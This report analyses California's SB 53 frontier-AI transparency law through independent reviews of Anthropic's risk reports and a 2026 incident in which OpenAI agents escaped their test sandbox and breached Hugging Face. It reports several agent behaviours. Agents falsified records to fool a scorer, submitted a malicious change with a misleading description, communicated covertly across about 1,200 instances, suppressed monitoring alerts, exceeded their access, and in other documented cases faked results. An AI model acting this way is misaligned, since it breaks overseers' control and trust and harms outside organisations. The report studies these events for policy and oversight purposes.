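*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the argument that Anthropic's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. The three METR researchers worked from the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and less because of Anthropic's safeguards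 or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring of its own AI agents was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is the most important finding for the debate about disclosure, because an equally skilled reader with only the public version would probably have been too optimistic. Anthropic may have had good reason to withhold the examples, since a list of weak points could help an attacker. SB 53 allows redactions for the same reason.

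Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, so the public learned of the problem because the company allowed it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions while Anthropic reviewed the draft.

A second METR project had much broader access and met more redactions. In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but said the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. METR's earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, on the February report, was harsher, saying that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low.

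The November review drew on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a wider study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to say when redactions mattered, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

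The evidence was withheld because of rival researchers, who are among the most capable readers of these documents. Other readers had to trust METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's. That is an improvement, because METR does not sell the models. But Cotra points out that when evaluators publish only a verdict, outsiders can't tell a careful investigation from a friendly one.

Redactions on this scale are avoidable. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside their companies. METR said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

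### Disclosing intentions or building evidence?

Critics of SB 53 think it should have required checks like these. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* compares the law with ten principles for governing AI. It rates the law's alignment as "partial" on three principles, including transparency, and "vague" on five, and finds the other two absent. It concludes that the principles call for demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance, while SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intentions."

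Some of the low ratings reflect a difference in purpose. For example, the law loses marks for ignoring intellectual property in training data, which has little to do with catastrophes. The phrase about intentions describes the frameworks fairly well, but it goes too far as a description of the law, because large developers must also summarize the results of their risk assessments and report incidents that have already happened. The analysis adds that the law has no way of checking whether anyone understands the disclosures, a point Ben-Shahar and Schneider would recognize.

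Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argues that SB 53 would be inadequate as a national standard. A company could publish a framework saying that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. If it discovered a serious danger in a model already in use, SB 53 would not require it to reduce that danger. ARI expects that, without audits, enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions, and so would reach only fairly egregious cases. The Midas Project's complaint fits this description. ARI considered New York's original RAISE Act a better model, but New York has since removed the limit on releases that ARI admired.

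The main defense of SB 53 is that it was never meant to be the final law on the subject. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues argue, much as Ball and Kokotajlo do, that lawmakers need evidence before they can write good rules, and they see SB 53 as a way to supply it. On this view, even a weak framework has some value, because it shows legislators what a company is unwilling to promise.

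Some of the people making this defense helped design the approach. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the Carnegie writers, was among the three leaders of the California Report and now works at Anthropic. The Carnegie writers do say that California still needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents. They also treat the level of detail in frameworks as an open choice for the state. They describe SB 53 as empowering government bodies to verify companies' claims, which is harder to accept because the law gives no agency a right to inspect a company's records.

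ARI and the Carnegie writers disagree less than they seem to. ARI objects mainly to copying SB 53 into federal law, because Congress might take years to update it, and accepts that California can amend its own law more easily. Both want someone to verify what companies say. The weakest point in the defense is that much of the most revealing material about Anthropic has so far come from a report SB 53 did not require and from reviewers the company chose to admit. A legislature that wants to rely on such evidence would have to require it, or accept that companies may stop providing it.

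Passing stronger rules appears to have become politically easier. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it said that the law should go further (Fortune, 2026). One expert told the magazine that this could also hinder OpenAI's competitors. OpenAI's statement came a month after its models hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, so the incident may have done more to change the company's position than anything in the published frameworks.

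Requiring audits would not be enough by itself. Cotra argues that talk of verification is premature, because companies seldom make claims that an auditor could test. She would start with investigations that produce new evidence, and would have evaluators publish as much of it as they can. An auditor could confirm that a company had followed its procedures and still not know whether those procedures made its models safe. For example, in the version of its RSP that Stelling and colleagues scored, Anthropic promised an outside compliance review about once a year, but limited the review to procedure and excluded "substantive outcomes."

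## What happened when a serious incident tested SB 53?

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped the environment meant to contain them during an internal test of their hacking ability and gained unauthorized access to Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face, which runs a public platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models had caused it.

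OpenAI lost control of its models, one of them unreleased, and they harmed an outsider. SB 53 had been in force for more than six months, but it probably did not require OpenAI to tell California anything about the incident.

### Was it a critical safety incident?

Developers must report four kinds of event to OES:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
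- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

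New York and Illinois use the same definition, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). The paper, written for the Institute for Law and AI in the days after OpenAI's announcement, applies each category to the breach.

The first three require actual harm. The breach injured nobody, so it did not meet the statute's definition of a loss of control, although the phrase describes the event well. It was also far too small to count as a catastrophic risk.

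That left the fourth category, which requires several conditions to hold at once. Arnold and Llerena thought the models might have deceived OpenAI, since they bypassed its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information. But the models might simply have used every available means to finish the task, and in July the public could not tell whether they had tried to hide what they did.

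The condition about evaluations was easier to meet. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skill on set tasks, not to provoke deception or an attack on a real company. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the statute better, because the exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit the deceptive behavior.

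They considered increased catastrophic risk the hardest condition to meet. Most improvements in a model's abilities make the possible consequences of its actions more serious, and a breach with limited financial harm is far less severe than mass casualties. They concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report.

Their analysis came a month before the best evidence about deception. On 26 August, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, published the results of an outside inquiry in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that at least 20 percent of the AI agents whose records they studied showed clear interest in tampering with those records. About 7 percent falsified some entries, though only in small tests that were easy to spot.

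Whenever the agents' written reasoning discussed tampering, the aim was to fool an automated scorer, not a human. In a shorter summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans." In one of the most severe examples, an agent submitted a malicious software change with a misleading description. The target was Hugging Face, whereas the statute concerns models that deceive their own developer.

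California could respond that the scorer was part of OpenAI's test and that the statute doesn't require intent to deceive a person. OpenAI could reply that a grading program is neither a control nor a monitor. The inquiry strengthens the argument for deception but doesn't settle it. The researchers also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the breach, to analyze the records, and they worried that its summaries might make the agents' deceptive behavior look too innocent.

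The findings also bear on catastrophic risk. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep separate found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators gave a personal opinion that it was "a major warning shot." However, the statute does not define how large an increase in risk is "material," and the developer judges this first when it decides whether to file a report.

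Before the inquiry's evidence was public, California officials had concluded that the hack did not have to be reported. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, said that it "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. An OES spokesperson later told the San Francisco news site Mission Local that SB 53 was not intended to require reports of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

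Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, told the hearing, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." Because incident reports are confidential, even the legislator responsible for the subject could not tell whether companies were complying. Her remark is not evidence that they were breaking the law.

A report to OES would have added little in this case, because OpenAI's public announcement covered much of the brief information such a report must contain. The high threshold matters more for incidents a company would prefer not to disclose.

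### How the information came out

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and made it public. OpenAI maintains that it did not know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it about the attack. This exposes a weakness in any reporting duty that, like SB 53's, begins when the developer discovers an incident, because a company that monitors its tests poorly will have less to report. METR has told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems or written instructions to control models under test (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*).

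OpenAI then volunteered much more than SB 53 would have required. It disclosed further events at a security conference in August and published a 37-page technical report on the same day as the outside inquiry's 91-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). It gave the METR and Redwood researchers about 1,300 agent transcripts, invited them back twice when they found gaps in the data, and let them question its staff.

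OpenAI also controlled what the inquiry could examine. Under an agreement reached on 29 July, the researchers worked at its offices for six days and answered seven questions on topics such as the models involved, their instructions and whether they concealed their actions. The inquiry covered 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI has said that agents communicated without permission during training in May and continued to compromise its systems after 13 July, but the researchers could not investigate either.

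The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's investigation and planned fixes. A regulator would probably ask about these subjects first. Nathan Calvin of Encode praised the researchers' report but told Mission Local that it barely touched on OpenAI's organizational failures, including what the company knew and when.

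The researchers could not run the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the inquiry. They reported that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. The researchers stood by their conclusions, but admitted that they had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future and that this affected some decisions about drafting and redaction.

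These difficulties are common when evaluators depend on a company's permission. An earlier Planned Obsolescence post, about a METR study of several companies, says evaluators had to justify in advance why each piece of information was relevant to risk, which made it hard to discover problems nobody had thought to ask about. A friend of the author compared this to inspecting a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors.

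After the breach, METR called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be allowed to run the models involved and study their training data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 cases of agents from major developers defying users' intentions, escaping test environments or faking results.

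The public learned of other incidents without any state report. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems. Reuters linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed May incident in which agents took over a German website. SB 53 did not cover these incidents either, according to Mission Local.

### The attorney general's lawsuit

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, had opened a formal investigation by September. At the end of that month he served OpenAI with a subpoena (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court.

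In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring while assuring the public that its tests were secure. He also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. According to the complaint, the company recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

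Bonta accuses OpenAI of refusing to provide details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company." He says it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If he is right, the public knows how many incidents there were but not how serious most of them were. Some of the 80 may have been trivial and others worse than the breach of Hugging Face.

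The lawsuit claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unfair, unlawful and deceptive business practices, and that its testing is a public nuisance, an activity that endangers the public. Bonta wants a court order changing the company's practices, repayment of money people lost, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). He also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices he calls risky (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

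The complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute on its title page, but does not mention SB 53 there or in its introduction. SB 53 could still have a supporting role, because the Unfair Competition Law lets the state sue over business practices that violate other statutes. But Bonta led with older, more general laws, even though SB 53 allows much larger penalties per violation.

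He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own policies. These allegations resemble breaches of SB 53's rules on false statements and published frameworks, but he relied on older laws instead. The complaint does not explain why, though he may have considered the older laws a better fit because they do not require him to connect each statement or policy to a catastrophe.

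OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. Spokesperson Drew Pusateri pointed to the technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for disclosing misbehavior by its models. He added that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). No court has yet decided whether OpenAI withheld information or broke any law.

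Bonta also used OpenAI's own disclosures against it. Boone reports that the complaint cites OpenAI's October announcement that AI agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. Their behavior looks closer to SB 53's fourth category than the attack on Hugging Face does. The public can't find out whether OpenAI reported it to OES.

### Would a different law have worked better?

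One could argue that voluntary disclosure was enough. OpenAI identified itself within five days of Hugging Face's announcement, and it had disclosed a separate escape by another unreleased model the day before. Together, its report and the outside inquiry gave the public far more detail than a confidential notice to OES would have.

But OpenAI disclosed the breach after its victim had, and it chose which questions outsiders could answer. The admission about 80 incidents came in dealings with an official who could demand information. Arnold and Llerena add that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that stay silent. The lawsuit may strengthen that incentive to say less, even if its claims are justified.

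Arnold and Llerena favor a wider reporting duty. They point out that officials often need an investigation to learn whether a model was deceptive or an incident signaled greater danger, yet the law makes reporting depend on these facts. They would have companies report model theft and loss of control even when nobody is hurt, along with unexpected events that reveal dangerous capabilities or security failures. To limit the burden, a company could send a brief notice during an emergency and a full account afterward.

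On 21 August, eighteen days after Hugging Face's chief executive called for mandatory disclosure of such hacks, OpenAI also asked California to change SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. A monitoring duty would address companies' failure to notice what their models do.

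However, OpenAI's narrow definition of a serious incident covered conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information. That includes the attack on Hugging Face, but not an attack by agents on the developer's own systems, which Bonta says also happened. OpenAI separately asked for stronger cybersecurity protections inside companies. Calvin welcomed the request because many policymakers were still surprised that a model could be dangerous before its release.

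The request came ten days before the legislative session ended on 31 August, and there is no sign that lawmakers amended SB 53 before it ended. OES cannot widen the reporting duty by regulation, as New York's new office can, so the legislature would have to make any change.

A lower threshold would help officials learn that an incident had occurred, but they would still need a way to find out what went wrong. Arnold and Llerena therefore also want agencies to have investigative powers and permission to share their findings with people who can act on them. Bonta's experience supports their proposal, since he obtained the number of incidents through an investigation that did not depend on SB 53's reporting duty. His experience also suggests that a court may have to enforce a subpoena when a company resists it.

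Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident because it gave the state several ways to get involved. In July he had told KQED that he still considered SB 53 strong. His claim about SB 1047 is plausible, but nobody can test it, and he has an interest in defending the bill. Newsom's office answered that the governor had signed SB 53 and that the law was designed to allow updates as threats changed.

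The more persuasive part of the argument for SB 1047 is that it would have required annual outside audits. Auditors might have examined OpenAI's test environment before July, without waiting for an incident or the company's invitation, though they might have missed the flaw.

California has since enacted two laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, that establish a state-recognized framework for AI audits, including independent verification organizations, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). These organizations could provide some of the expertise that OES lacks, but SB 53 as Newsom signed it does not require frontier developers to give them access.
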